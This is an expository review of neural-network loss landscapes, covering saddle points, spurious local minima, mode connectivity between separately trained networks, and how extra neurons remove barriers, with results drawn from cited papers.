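High dimension alone does not rid a loss surface of bad local minima. On certain random surfaces with many dimensions, local minima are a tiny share of the stationary points, and most of them have similarly low loss. But a neural network's loss surface isn't random in this way. Some networks provably have local minima that are worse than the best solution, and gradient descent can end in them more than half the time. The theory about saddle points is firmer. Gradient descent almost never ends at one, although it can spend a long time nearby.

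### How rare are minima on a random surface?

The argument that large networks have no bad local minima starts from Fisher's idea that peaks and minima are rare among the stationary points of a surface with many dimensions. It adds the claims that the few remaining minima have low loss and that the loss surfaces of networks are like the random surfaces physicists have analysed.

If the n directions curved up or down independently, the share of minima would be 2⁻ⁿ. But the curvatures are the eigenvalues of one matrix, the Hessian, so they are not independent. Dean and Majumdar, in *Large Deviations of Extreme Eigenvalues of Random Matrices*, calculated the chance that a large symmetric matrix of random Gaussian numbers has only positive eigenvalues:

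P ≈ exp(−0.2747n²)

For n = 100, the probability that all the eigenvalues are positive is roughly 1 in 10¹²⁰⁰, compared with 1 in 10³⁰ for independent directions. The eigenvalues of a random matrix behave as if they repel each other, like electric charges on a line, and they normally spread out on both sides of zero. Making them all positive squeezes them together, which gets harder as the number of pairs grows, and that number grows as n². The effect appears even in two dimensions, where both eigenvalues are positive about 15 per cent of the time instead of 25 per cent.

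Minima are much less rare than this formula implies. *The statistics of critical points of Gaussian fields on large-dimensional spaces* (Bray and Dean, 2006) studies Gaussian fields, which are random surfaces on which nearby points have related heights. At the stationary points of such a surface, all the eigenvalues can shift up or down together and keep their spacing, which is far more likely than their being squeezed closer together. The paper's formulas imply that a fraction of about e⁻ⁿ of stationary points are minima, or 1 in 10⁴³ for n = 100.

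Even if minima are a small share of critical points, there can still be many of them, as with the peaks of a House-of-Cards landscape. If the surface covers a large enough region, the expected number of minima grows exponentially with n.

### Why most of these minima have low loss

On a Gaussian field, the shift in the eigenvalues depends on height. A point far below the average height probably has higher ground all around it, so the surface tends to curve upward there, and by the same reasoning it tends to curve downward at points far above the average.

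Bray and Dean showed that the eigenvalues at a typical stationary point have the same spread at every height, but their centre rises linearly as the height falls. If height represents loss, half of the directions at a typical stationary point of average loss curve downward. Halfway between average loss and a lower threshold, about 20 per cent do. Below the threshold, the typical stationary point is a minimum. Minima also exist above the threshold, but most minima lie close to a single low level of loss, and exponentially fewer lie far above it.

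This low level need not be close to the lowest loss on the surface. In Bray and Dean's formulas, the level of a typical minimum doesn't depend on the size of the region, but the lowest minimum gets lower as the region grows. Azaïs and Delmas (2025), in *Landscape k-complexity of isotropic centered Gaussian fields*, also found that the pattern depends on how fast the region's volume grows with dimension. Of the three regimes they identified, only one has stationary points in layers, with different numbers of downward-curving directions at different heights. So even on a random surface, a local minimum isn't always nearly as good as the best one.

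### Measurements on small networks

Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*, tested whether neural networks follow Bray and Dean's pattern. They trained small networks to classify handwritten digits and photographs of objects, all reduced to 10 by 10 pixels. They searched for stationary points with Newton's method, which uses the Hessian to estimate where the gradient is zero and moves there. Unlike gradient descent, it is attracted to saddle points as well as minima.

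For the digits, half of the 200 searches began near weights from earlier training runs and half from random weights. For the photographs, the searches began from 100 networks that had trained for different lengths of time. In both cases, points with higher loss had a larger share of downward-curving directions, as the theory predicts. But the eigenvalues did not have the spread expected of a random matrix, and many were close to zero. Dauphin and colleagues concluded that saddle points, not bad local minima, were the main obstacle to training.

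The searches may not have found stationary points. *Critical Point-Finding Methods Reveal Gradient-Flat Regions of Deep Network Losses* (Frye, Simon and colleagues, 2020) showed that Newton's method can fail when some eigenvalues of the Hessian are zero. If the gradient points in a direction with no curvature, the method can't use the Hessian to estimate where the gradient will vanish, so the search can stop at a point where the loss still slopes.

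Frye and colleagues first tried such searches on a linear network, whose stationary points they could calculate exactly. The searches gave the right relationship between loss and curvature when the researchers accepted only points with extremely small gradients, but a badly wrong one when they were less strict. When they gave the same network nonlinear neurons, the searches ended at points with gradients many orders of magnitude larger, yet the relationship looked very similar to the one Dauphin and colleagues had reported. The 2014 paper doesn't give its gradient cutoff, so its results are weak evidence about true stationary points. They may instead describe sloping regions with little curvature along the slope.

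### The spin-glass model

*The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks* (Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues, 2014) tried to explain why the loss surfaces of networks should resemble random surfaces. It compared the loss with the energy of a spherical spin glass, a physical model based on magnets with irregularly aligned spins. The networks it studied used ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The output of such a network is a sum over the paths from input to output on which every neuron is active. Each path contributes its input multiplied by the weights along it. The energy of a spin glass is a similar sum, with spins in place of weights and random numbers in place of inputs.

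Choromanska and colleagues needed several assumptions to make the two sums equivalent. They treated the input to every path as an independent random number, although many paths share an input. A network that takes 100 pixel values as input and has one layer of 500 hidden neurons has 50,000 paths, so their model replaces the 100 values with 50,000 independent ones. They also assumed that every path is equally likely to be active, whatever the input. They assumed that most weights are redundant, that the distinct ones are spread evenly through the network, and that the sum of their squares is fixed. They acknowledge that some of these assumptions are "possibly unrealistic".

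Under these assumptions, known results about spin glasses apply to large networks. Above a certain loss, almost every stationary point is a saddle with many downward-curving directions, and local minima far above that level are exponentially rare. Between that level and the global minimum, the stationary points form layers. The lowest layer contains only minima, the next also contains saddles with one downward-curving direction, and so on.

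The researchers also trained 1,000 networks at each of five sizes, from 25 to 500 hidden neurons, on images of digits. Losses on test images varied less among the larger networks, even after rescaling to allow for differences in average loss. Training loss also became a poorer guide to test loss as size increased, with the correlation between them falling from 0.76 to 0.41. This is good evidence that size made training results more consistent in these networks, but much weaker evidence for the spin-glass explanation, because size could have this effect for other reasons.

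Baskerville, Keating and colleagues extended the analysis beyond ReLU neurons in *The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions* (2020), but described the original assumptions about networks and data as very strong. According to *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks* (2023), researchers in more recent work use surfaces like those of spin glasses as a simple setting for studying gradient descent in many dimensions, and no longer try to derive networks from spin glasses.

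### Networks with bad local minima

The structure of a network makes its Hessian different from a random matrix. For example, multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by any positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the network's output unchanged. The loss is therefore constant along a curve in weight space, and the Hessian has a zero eigenvalue at any stationary point on that curve. A random matrix almost never has an eigenvalue of exactly zero. Calculations that assume every direction curves either up or down therefore leave out flat directions, which are common in networks.

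Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, found that more dimensions can even make training less reliable. They trained networks with one layer of ReLU neurons to copy a target network with the same number of neurons, so a perfect copy was always possible. The loss was an average over all possible inputs, so a shortage of data could not cause failure. They ran gradient descent 1,000 times for each network size and counted how often it ended close to a spurious local minimum, one that is not a global minimum.

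| Neurons | Weights | Runs that ended near a spurious minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 36 | 0.3% |
| 10 | 100 | 34.6% |
| 15 | 225 | 80.3% |
| 20 | 400 | 94% |

Gradient descent stops near a minimum, not exactly on it, so the researchers had to prove that these minima exist. They used a computer to prove that the gradient at the end of a run was tiny and that the surface curved upward in every direction there. They also calculated a limit on how quickly the curvature could change nearby. Together, these results show that the loss is higher everywhere on a small sphere around the end point than at its center, so the sphere must contain a local minimum.

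These minima are worse than the best solution, but they aren't very bad. With 20 neurons, their average loss was 0.033, about 1 per cent of the loss from always guessing the average output. They also depend on the learner having no spare neurons. None of the runs with at least two extra neurons ended in a spurious minimum, and *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2022) proves that one or two extra neurons turn certain families of these minima into saddles.

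*Sub-Optimal Local Minima Exist for Neural Networks with Almost All Non-Linear Activations* (2019) proves that wide networks can also have spurious minima, even when a hidden layer has at least as many neurons as there are training examples. The proof covers almost all inputs and a range of desired outputs too large to dismiss as a coincidence.

Bad local minima can exist in networks of any width without mattering in practice, as a simple case with ReLU neurons shows. Suppose every hidden neuron receives a negative input for every training example. The neurons then all output zero, and small changes to their weights have no effect. If the output bias is at its best value, the network is at a bad local minimum where it gives the same output for every example. This minimum exists however wide the network is, but a wide network with random initial weights is extremely unlikely to start with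 all its neurons inactive.

The share of stationary points that are minima is also a poor guide to where training ends. Bray and Dean's calculation counts every stationary point equally, whether or not a search would reach it. On a House-of-Cards landscape with 1,000 loci, only about one genotype in a thousand is a peak, but every adaptive walk ends on one. Similarly, gradient descent could pass a vast number of saddles and still end in a bad minimum. The outcome depends on how likely training is to start at a point that leads to each minimum.

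### Why gradient descent leaves saddle points

Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers*, illustrate how gradient descent avoids saddles with the function

f(x, y) = ½x² + ¼y⁴ − ½y²

The loss function x²/2 − y²/2 + y⁴/4 has a saddle at (0, 0) and minima at (0, 1) and (0, −1). With learning rate η, each step of gradient descent changes x to (1 − η)x and y to (1 + η)y − ηy³. If y starts at exactly zero, it stays there and the search converges to the saddle. If y starts even slightly off zero, it moves away from zero and the search leaves the saddle. The starting points that lead to the saddle form a line, and a point chosen at random from the plane has zero probability of lying on it.

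Lee and colleagues proved that the same holds for any strict saddle, a saddle with at least one negative eigenvalue. Near the saddle, the points from which gradient descent converges to it lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the whole space, and so have no volume. Gradient descent can also reach this surface from farther away, but tracing its steps backwards from a set with no volume always gives another set with no volume. The proof requires a smooth function and a learning rate below 1/L, where L is an upper bound on how fast the gradient can change.

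The original result covered only isolated saddles. *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers* (2016) extends it to saddles that form continuous sets. This matters for neural networks because rescaling their neurons can turn one saddle into a curve of saddles.

Not all saddles in neural networks are strict. For example, a chain of three weights trained to have a product of 1 has the loss (w₁w₂w₃ − 1)². When all three weights are zero, the gradient and all the eigenvalues of the Hessian are zero, so the theorem doesn't apply. The point is still a saddle, because increasing all three weights together lowers the loss.

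Gradient descent can also take a long time to leave a strict saddle. If the surface has a curvature of −1 in some direction and the learning rate is 0.1, the distance from the saddle in that direction grows by 10 per cent per step. A search that starts a millionth of a unit away needs about 120 steps to get a tenth of a unit away. With a curvature of −0.01, it needs about 11,500 steps.

Such a plateau can look like a local minimum. Dauphin and colleagues trained a network with seven hidden layers to reproduce images of digits, and its error stopped falling at about 1.0. They then switched to a method that takes larger steps in directions where the error surface curves only slightly, whether upward or downward, and the error fell to 0.57. This suggests that ordinary training had reached a plateau, possibly around a saddle, rather than a local minimum.

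Du, Lee and colleagues (2017) proved in *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points* that the delay at saddle points can be exponentially long, even for fairly natural starting points and functions. Adding small random perturbations reduces it to polynomial time. The random batches in stochastic gradient descent provide some noise, but Lee and colleagues point out that this noise is often too weak in some directions to meet the conditions of earlier proofs about escaping saddles.

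### The edge of stability

A network with a billion weights has a Hessian with 10¹⁸ entries, so researchers can't examine all its eigenvalues as they can for a small network. But they can estimate the largest ones, which affect whether gradient descent can settle into a minimum.

Near the floor of a valley with curvature λ, each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the floor by 1 − ηλ. If λ is greater than 2/η, every step overshoots the floor and ends farther away on the other side. With a learning rate of 0.01, the limit is a curvature of 200, and at a curvature of 210 each step would make the distance 10 per cent larger. Gradient descent therefore can't settle in a minimum that is too sharply curved for its learning rate, even if the loss rises in every direction around it.

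In 2021, Jeremy Cohen and colleagues reported that networks trained by gradient descent on the full training set, without random batches, often train close to this limit. The largest curvature typically rose to about 2/η and then stayed near that value. The loss went up and down from step to step but still fell over longer periods. Researchers call this the edge of stability. Because of it, proofs that require a learning rate below 1/L often don't describe how people actually train networks.

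### Training along a river valley

Training can also make progress for a long time without approaching a stationary point. *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (2024) compares the loss surface to a valley with steep hillsides and a river that slopes gently down its floor. The noise in stochastic gradient descent makes the weights bounce between the hillsides while they slowly move downstream.

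The paper uses this picture to explain a training schedule in which the learning rate rises briefly, stays high for most of training and then falls. A high learning rate moves the weights downstream faster but makes them bounce higher up the hillsides. In a simple valley with constant noise, the speed downstream and the extra loss from bouncing are both roughly proportional to the learning rate. When the learning rate falls, the weights settle towards the river and the extra loss disappears, but the progress downstream remains. The loss can therefore drop quickly at the end of training even though most of the useful movement happened earlier.

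The paper's theorems apply to surfaces assumed to have this shape, so they don't prove that the loss surfaces of large models have it. If those surfaces do have it, a training run can end beside a river that still slopes downward. The run would then have stopped before reaching any local minimum, good or bad, and more training would lower the loss further.

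## Are separately trained networks joined by low-loss paths?

Separately trained networks can usually be joined by a low-loss path if the path may curve. Researchers have found such curves between many pairs of networks, with the loss staying close to its value at the ends. A straight line between two such networks normally crosses a region of high loss, often because similar neurons are in a different order in each. Reordering the neurons lowers this barrier and sometimes removes it, but so far it has not fully removed the barrier between large language models.

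### Measuring a barrier

Let w_A and w_B be the weights of two trained networks. The points on the straight line between them are the weighted averages (1 − t)w_A + t·w_B, where t runs from 0 to 1. The loss barrier, which Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, define in this way, is

B = max over t of { ℓ((1 − t)w_A + t·w_B) − [(1 − t)ℓ(w_A) + t·ℓ(w_B)] }

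The part in square brackets is the loss expected from a steady slope between the two ends, so a steady descent from a worse network to a better one doesn't count as a barrier. If both ends have a loss of 0.1 and the loss between them peaks at 2.5, the barrier is 2.4. Two networks are linearly mode connected if B is close to zero, where a "mode" is a trained solution.

For a curved path φ(t) from w_A to w_B, φ(t) replaces the weighted average in the formula. There are infinitely many such paths, and the true barrier is the one on the path with the lowest maximum loss. This path corresponds to the one Saona and colleagues used in their proof, which connects two peaks and keeps its lowest point as high as possible. Nobody can find the best path exactly in a space with millions of dimensions, so the barrier on any path researchers find is only an upper limit on the true barrier.

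### Two searches for curved paths

Two groups found low-loss curves independently in 2018. Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, trained two networks from different random weights and connected them by a curve with one adjustable point θ, which is itself a full set of weights:

φ(t) = (1 − t)²w_A + 2t(1 − t)θ + t²w_B

They kept both ends fixed. At each step, they picked a random t, computed the loss of the network at φ(t) on a batch of training data, and updated θ by gradient descent to reduce that loss. The table gives the highest training loss they found for image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, which are sets of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes.

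| Network and data | At the ends | On the straight line | On the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 0.040 | 2.569 | 0.040 |
| ResNet-158, CIFAR-10 | 0.015 | 2.613 | 0.022 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 0.141 | 4.941 | 0.141 |
| ResNet-164, CIFAR-100 | 0.080 | 5.530 | 0.098 |

In the middle of the straight line between the two trained networks, VGG-16 misclassified 90 per cent of the CIFAR-10 test images, which is no better than guessing. On the curve, its error never exceeded 7.01 per cent, the error of the worse of the two networks.

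Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, borrowed a method that chemists use to study how molecules change shape. They placed a few points on the straight line between two networks and moved each by gradient descent, but only at right angles to the path. This let the points move to lower loss without sliding along the path towards the ends. After each round, they added points wherever the loss between two neighbours was much higher than expected. If the loss along the path was still high, they looked for a detour through a third network, since joining two paths end to end gives a barrier no higher than the worse of the two.

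They did this for ten solutions of each kind of network. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, the training loss was 0.016 at the ends of an average path and 0.032 at its highest point, compared with 2.3 for an untrained network. The test error rose from 8.5 to 8.9 per cent.

More of the barrier remained on CIFAR-100. The highest loss on the path between ResNet-56 networks was 0.298, seven times the loss at the ends. During ordinary training, the loss fell below that level about halfway through. Draxler and colleagues conclude that barriers shrink as networks get wider and deeper. Their simpler networks mostly fit this trend, but ResNet-56 had higher barriers than the shallower ResNet-44 on both sets of images. The search may just have found worse paths for ResNet-56.

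Both groups checked that the networks they had connected did not all compute the same function. Draxler and colleagues found that at most 70 per cent of the images misclassified by one ResNet or DenseNet solution were also misclassified by another. Garipov and colleagues found that combining the predictions of the network at one end of the curve with those of a network 40 per cent of the way along it worked as well as combining the predictions of the networks at both ends. The curve therefore passes through networks that make different mistakes, whereas rescaling the neurons of a single network would leave its mistakes unchanged.

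Low-loss paths also exist outside image classification. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) reports that the training loss stays below 0.0015 along some paths between networks trained separately to add numbers modulo 97.

### Why averaging two equivalent networks can fail

The neurons in a hidden layer can be reordered without changing what the network computes, as long as each keeps its incoming and outgoing weights. A layer of 50 neurons has 50! possible orders, or about 3 × 10⁶⁴. Two training runs that start from different random weights would end up with matching orders only by chance.

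A network with two neurons shows the consequence. It has one input x, no biases, and the output

v₁·ReLU(u₁x) + v₂·ReLU(u₂x)

Network A has u₁ = 1, u₂ = −1 and v₁ = v₂ = 1. Its first neuron responds to positive inputs and its second to negative ones, so its output is |x|. Network B has u₁ = −1 and u₂ = 1 but is otherwise the same, so it also computes |x|. Averaging their weights gives u₁ = u₂ = 0, so the averaged network outputs 0 for every input. If the training examples are x = 1 and x = −1, each with a desired output of 1, A and B both have a loss of 0 and their average has a loss of 1. Swapping B's neurons makes its weights identical to A's, which removes the barrier.

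Curved paths also cross this barrier. On any path from A to B, u₁ changes from 1 to −1, so it is zero at some point. At that point only the second neuron can respond, and it can't respond to both positive and negative inputs. The network therefore outputs zero for at least one of the two examples, and the loss is at least ½. Draxler and colleagues describe a similar swap in another small network, where one spare neuron is enough to create a path with no barrier.

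*Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves that, in linear networks with invertible weight matrices, the zero-loss solutions fall into separate pieces according to the signs of the matrices' determinants. No continuous path of zero-loss solutions connects the pieces, but swapping two neurons flips a sign and moves a network from one piece to another.

The failed average of two networks resembles an unfit hybrid between two populations that each evolved only through increases in fitness. In both cases, a bad midpoint doesn't mean that either population had to pass through low fitness, or either network through high loss, to get where it is.

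### Reordering neurons

In 2021, Rahim Entezari and colleagues conjectured that the barriers between wide networks are due to differences in the order of their neurons. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) restates the conjecture for sufficiently wide networks trained by stochastic gradient descent. With high probability, the straight line between solutions should have almost no barrier once their neurons are suitably ordered.

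*Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth et al., 2022) introduced practical ways to find such an order. One of them, weight matching, needs no training data. It pairs neurons in the two networks that have similar incoming and outgoing weights. Reordering one layer changes the best match for the layers next to it, so the method goes through the layers repeatedly. These methods connected large ResNets by straight lines with no loss barrier, in seconds to minutes.

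They could not do the same for thin networks, and concluded that neuron order is a necessary part of the explanation but not all of it. According to Theus and colleagues, the barrier-free ResNets also used a modified form of normalization, the step that rescales signals inside a network. Later work extended the result to the usual form. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) questions whether reordering is necessary. Its averaged networks improved steadily with width until they matched the originals, without any reordering.

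In the weaker version of the conjecture, each pair of networks may need its own reordering. This would not be enough to put all solutions in a single basin, because reordering networks B and C to match network A doesn't guarantee that B and C then match each other.

### Runs that share a start

Two networks can also be linearly connected without any reordering if they were once the same network. In 2020, Jonathan Frankle and colleagues studied pairs of runs that branch from one partly trained network and continue with different random batches. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) summarises their finding that networks that branch early in training can end up with a low-loss straight line between them.

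This result is less surprising because the copies inherit the same order of neurons. But it suggests that a network settles into one of the linearly disconnected regions early, and that most of training takes place within that region.

Developers of language models often fine-tune copies of one pretrained model, training each copy a little further for a particular task. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that such copies are much more strongly linearly connected than independently trained models, and that their shared pretrained start is the most important factor. Developers can therefore often merge fine-tuned copies by averaging their weights.

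### Transformers and language models

Reordering neurons is not enough to align transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, because their weights can also change in other ways without affecting the output. A transformer's layers all read from and write to a shared list of numbers, the residual stream. Rotating this list leaves the output unchanged if every layer's weights rotate to match. In the attention heads, which move information between words, only certain products of weight matrices affect the output. Multiplying one matrix by any invertible matrix, not just a rotation, therefore changes nothing if its partner is multiplied by the inverse.

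Theus and colleagues used these wider symmetries to align pairs of small transformers. They began with weight matching, then adjusted the alignment by gradient descent to lower the loss of averages near the midpoint between the two networks. For image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, this reduced the barrier from 1.69 to zero. A restricted version that could reorder the residual stream but not rotate it left a barrier of 0.45. For small language models in the style of GPT-2, the barrier fell from 4.35 to 0.41, compared with 1.58 for the restricted version.

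Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, extended the approach to models with up to about 7 billion weights. They transformed both networks instead of aligning one to the other.

| Pair of language models | Barrier before alignment | Barrier after alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 160 million weights | 6.28 | 0.18 |
| Pythia, 1 billion | 4.60 | 0.23 |
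| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 3.74 | 0.18 |
| Hugging Face test models, 1.8 billion | 7.50 | 0.55 |
| OLMo, 7 billion | 8.10 | 1.53 |

Weight matching alone did not help the billion-weight Pythia pair, whose barrier rose slightly to 4.75. The Pythia results are also a fairly easy test, because the two models in each pair learned from the same text, with duplicates removed for one. The Hugging Face models learned from different collections of text, and their barrier stayed higher. The remaining barrier between the OLMo models means that perplexity, a measure of uncertainty about the next piece of text, is about 4.6 times as high at the midpoint as in the original models.

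These figures probably understate the barriers on other text, because Li and Shen adjusted the alignment on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and measured the loss on held-out articles from the same collection. An average a tenth of the way between the billion-weight Pythia models predicted WikiText better than either original did, which suggests that the alignment had partly trained it for that kind of text. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the aligned average scored 64 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for the original and 36 per cent for an average made without alignment.

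*On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) reports linear connectivity in networks that divide their work among many subnetworks called experts. For these networks, the alignment also has to match the experts.

### The shape of the low-loss region

Draxler and colleagues suggest that trained solutions are points in one connected low-loss region rather than the floors of separate valleys. This resembles Gavrilets's holey landscapes, where nearly level ridges connect fit genotypes. Entezari's conjecture is more specific, because it implies that reordering the networks' neurons can bring solutions into a region where the loss also stays low along straight lines between them.

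*Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape* (Yu and Morozov, 2026) mentions an intermediate possibility from earlier research: the solutions of overparameterized networks often form a star domain, in which low-loss paths connect every solution to a central one. If those paths are straight, any two solutions are joined by a low-loss path with a single bend at the centre. Garipov and colleagues found low-loss paths with one bend, but this is only weak evidence for a common centre, because when they repeated the search between the same two VGG-16 networks, the new bend was 29.6 units from the old one, and the networks were only 50 units apart.

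The region's shape may also depend on how the networks were trained. Yu and Morozov trained small networks on handwritten digits, some with stochastic gradient descent and some with a method that also uses curvature. The second method reached lower training losses, but higher barriers separated its solutions. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) proves that in narrow networks, different training methods can lead to zero-loss regions with a real barrier between them. But Garipov and colleagues cite work that found low-loss curves between larger networks trained with different methods, batch sizes and learning rates.

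### Paths that training might not follow

Searches for low-loss curves start with two trained networks and adjust the whole path between them. A curve found this way proves that a route exists, but a training run at one end has no information about where the other end is and no slope to guide it there, much like a population on a neutral network.

A trained network can still move to nearby settings of its weights. Garipov and colleagues repeatedly raised and lowered a trained network's learning rate, saving a copy each time the rate was lowest. The copies differed enough that their combined predictions were better than the original network's. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, this method lowered the error by 0.56 percentage points with five more passes through the data.

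The networks at the ends of these curves also nearly always come from successful runs. Low-loss paths between good solutions don't help a run that has stopped in a bad local minimum, as many of Safran and Shamir's did. Finding out whether training gets past such minima requires studying the loss landscape between random starting weights and the first good solution, which these experiments don't cover.

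## Does adding parameters open routes around barriers?

Adding neurons often opens a route out of a bad local minimum. If a network has one hidden layer with at least as many neurons as training examples, such a route always exists. But some routes begin in flat regions of the loss landscape, where gradient descent has no slope to follow. And in at least one small problem, a bad minimum remains no matter how many neurons one adds.

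### Splitting a neuron

A hidden neuron with input weights w and output weight v contributes vσ(w·x) to the network's output, where σ is the fixed function it applies. If we replace it with two neurons that both have input weights w, and give them output weights λv and (1 − λ)v, their contributions add up to the original one for any λ. The network therefore computes the same function all along a line in the larger weight space, and that line corresponds to a single point in the original space. *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes* (Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues, 2025) credits Fukumizu and Amari with proving in 2000 that if the original point was stationary, so is every point on the line.

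A small example shows how this can open an exit. Suppose a network has to compute x₁² + x₂² from two independent inputs, each with a standard normal distribution, and its neurons square their weighted input. The best a single neuron can do is a function such as (4/3)x₁², with a mean squared error of 8/3. If we split it into two neurons with output weights of ½, and then give them opposite weights b and −b on x₂, the output is

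½(ax₁ + bx₂)² + ½(ax₁ − bx₂)² = a²x₁² + b²x₂²

At the split point, a² is 4/3 and b is 0. The single neuron's minimum has become a saddle, because the error falls as soon as b moves away from zero, and a downhill path leads to a perfect solution at a = b = 1.

The result depends on how the copies share the output weight. If they had output weights of 2 and −1, the network would compute a difference of two squares, which is zero or negative for some nonzero inputs. No such function has an error below 8/3, so the point would still be a local minimum.

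Ding, Li and Sun (2026), in *A Geometric Characterization of the Stationary Plateau for Two-Layer Neural Networks*, give the general condition for networks with one hidden layer, one output and a smooth σ. Suppose the narrow network is at a local minimum with a loss above zero. We can move the two copies' input weights apart by a small vector u while keeping their average, weighted by λ and 1 − λ, fixed. The loss then changes in proportion to λ(1 − λ)uᵀHu, where

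H = v Σ (ŷᵢ − yᵢ) σ″(w·xᵢ) xᵢxᵢᵀ

Here ŷᵢ is the network's output for example i, yᵢ is the desired output, and σ″ is the second derivative of σ. The signs of H's eigenvalues determine what kind of point each λ gives.

| Eigenvalues of H | λ between 0 and 1 | λ below 0 or above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| All positive | local minimum | saddle |
| All negative | saddle | local minimum |
| Some of each | saddle | saddle |

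The example with squares is a borderline version of the second row, because one of its eigenvalues is zero.

In all three rows, the points at λ = 0 and λ = 1 are saddles. A network at one of the local minima could therefore move along the line to a saddle without any change in loss, and descend from there. Gradient descent doesn't move along the line, because the gradient is zero everywhere on it. If the neuron's output doesn't respond to small changes in its input weights, every point on the line is a local minimum, and splitting the neuron doesn't open a path to lower loss.

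Martinelli and colleagues measured how often training stops on such lines. They trained networks of one to five neurons on a function of two inputs. When the networks had no biases, 10 to 30 per cent of runs ended with duplicated neurons, so a smaller network could have computed the same function, but almost no runs ended this way when the networks had biases. This is probably because a bias adds a row and a column to H, which makes it less likely that all the eigenvalues have the same sign.

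### Guarantees for wide networks

Splitting accounts only for minima that a wide network inherits from a narrower one. Venturi, Bandeira and Bruna (2018), in *Spurious Valleys in Two-layer Neural Network Optimization Landscapes*, studied the whole landscape. The weight settings with a loss of at most c may form several disconnected regions, and any of these regions without a global minimum is a spurious valley. A landscape has no spurious valleys if every starting point has a continuous path to a global minimum along which the loss never rises.

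Venturi and colleagues proved that a network with one hidden layer has no spurious valleys if it has at least as many hidden neurons as training examples. This holds for any continuous activation function σ and any loss that is convex in the network's output, such as squared error.

The reason is similar to what happens when a neuron splits. If the neurons respond to the examples independently enough, the output weights alone can fit the data, and moving them in a straight line towards the best fit never raises the loss. Otherwise, some neuron's responses are a combination of the others'. Transferring that neuron's output weight to the others leaves the network's outputs unchanged, and its input weights can then change freely until its responses are useful. Petersen and Zech also divide their proof into two cases, and in one they look for a path to more independent responses.

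This theorem is compatible with the bad minima that exist in wide networks, such as the one where every ReLU neuron is inactive. That minimum is flat, so an inactive neuron's output weight can move to zero, and its input weights can then change until the neuron becomes active, without affecting the loss. Changing its output weight can then lower the loss. But gradient descent never takes this route, because the gradient is zero at the start.

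The required width is also impractical for large datasets, since a million examples would require a million hidden neurons. If the inputs come from a continuous distribution instead of a finite set, a finite width is enough only when the activation function is a polynomial. For example, with 100 inputs and neurons that square their input, 5,050 neurons are enough. For many other activation functions, some data distributions produce spurious valleys at any width. But Venturi and colleagues also found that for ReLU-like functions, these valleys lie at low loss, and wide networks with random starting weights are very likely to avoid them.

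### One spare neuron

Spare neurons can also connect good solutions. *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Şimşek, Ged and colleagues, 2021) assumes that a task needs at least r neurons and that the solution with r neurons is unique except for the order of its neurons. There are then r! isolated solutions, one for each order. Adding one neuron joins them all into a single connected set with zero loss.

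A spare neuron with an output weight of zero makes it possible to put the neurons in any order. Its input weights can change until they match those of another neuron, and that neuron's output weight can then move to it. The other neuron is now the spare, and the process can repeat. In networks with several hidden layers, one spare neuron in each layer is enough. The proof requires a smooth activation function.

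Şimşek and colleagues mention earlier proofs that sufficiently wide networks with ReLU-like neurons also have connected global minima. But they add that Kuditipudi and colleagues constructed a finite dataset for which an overparameterized ReLU network has isolated global minima. Extra neurons therefore don't always connect the solutions.

Şimşek and colleagues also calculated how width affects the balance between solutions and saddles. The solutions form flat pieces, and so do the stationary points inherited from narrower networks. If a task needs 100 neurons and the network has 101, each minimum of a 99-neuron network produces about 24 times as many flat pieces as the solutions do. If the network has 1,000, the solutions' pieces outnumber those from each such minimum by more than 20,000 to one. This agrees with the observation that very wide networks train more reliably, but the evidence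 is indirect because the number of pieces doesn't determine how many starting points lead to each.

### Students wider than their teachers

Teacher-student experiments, which train a student network to match the outputs of a fixed teacher network, measure the effect of spare neurons more directly. The table gives the share of Safran and Shamir's runs that ended near a bad minimum when the student was as wide as its teacher and when it had one extra neuron.

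| Teacher's neurons | Failures with equal width | Failures with one extra neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% |
| 14 | 73.6% | 5.5% |
| 17 | 89.7% | 20.9% |
| 19 | 93.4% | 49.1% |

One spare neuron helped much less when the teacher was larger. Two spare neurons were enough in every case tested, but no student had more than 20 neurons in total, so larger teachers may require more spare ones. Şimşek and colleagues similarly found that, with a teacher of four neurons, only some students with five neurons reached zero loss, while students with 45 did so consistently.

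In the October 2026 preprint *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections*, Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues show that extra neurons don't always remove bad minima. Their teacher network has two inputs and three ReLU neurons, whose input weights point at 0, 150 and 240 degrees. Every student network with three or more neurons has a bad local minimum. In students with more than three, several neurons share one direction at this minimum, and splitting a neuron between them creates no immediate way to lower the loss.

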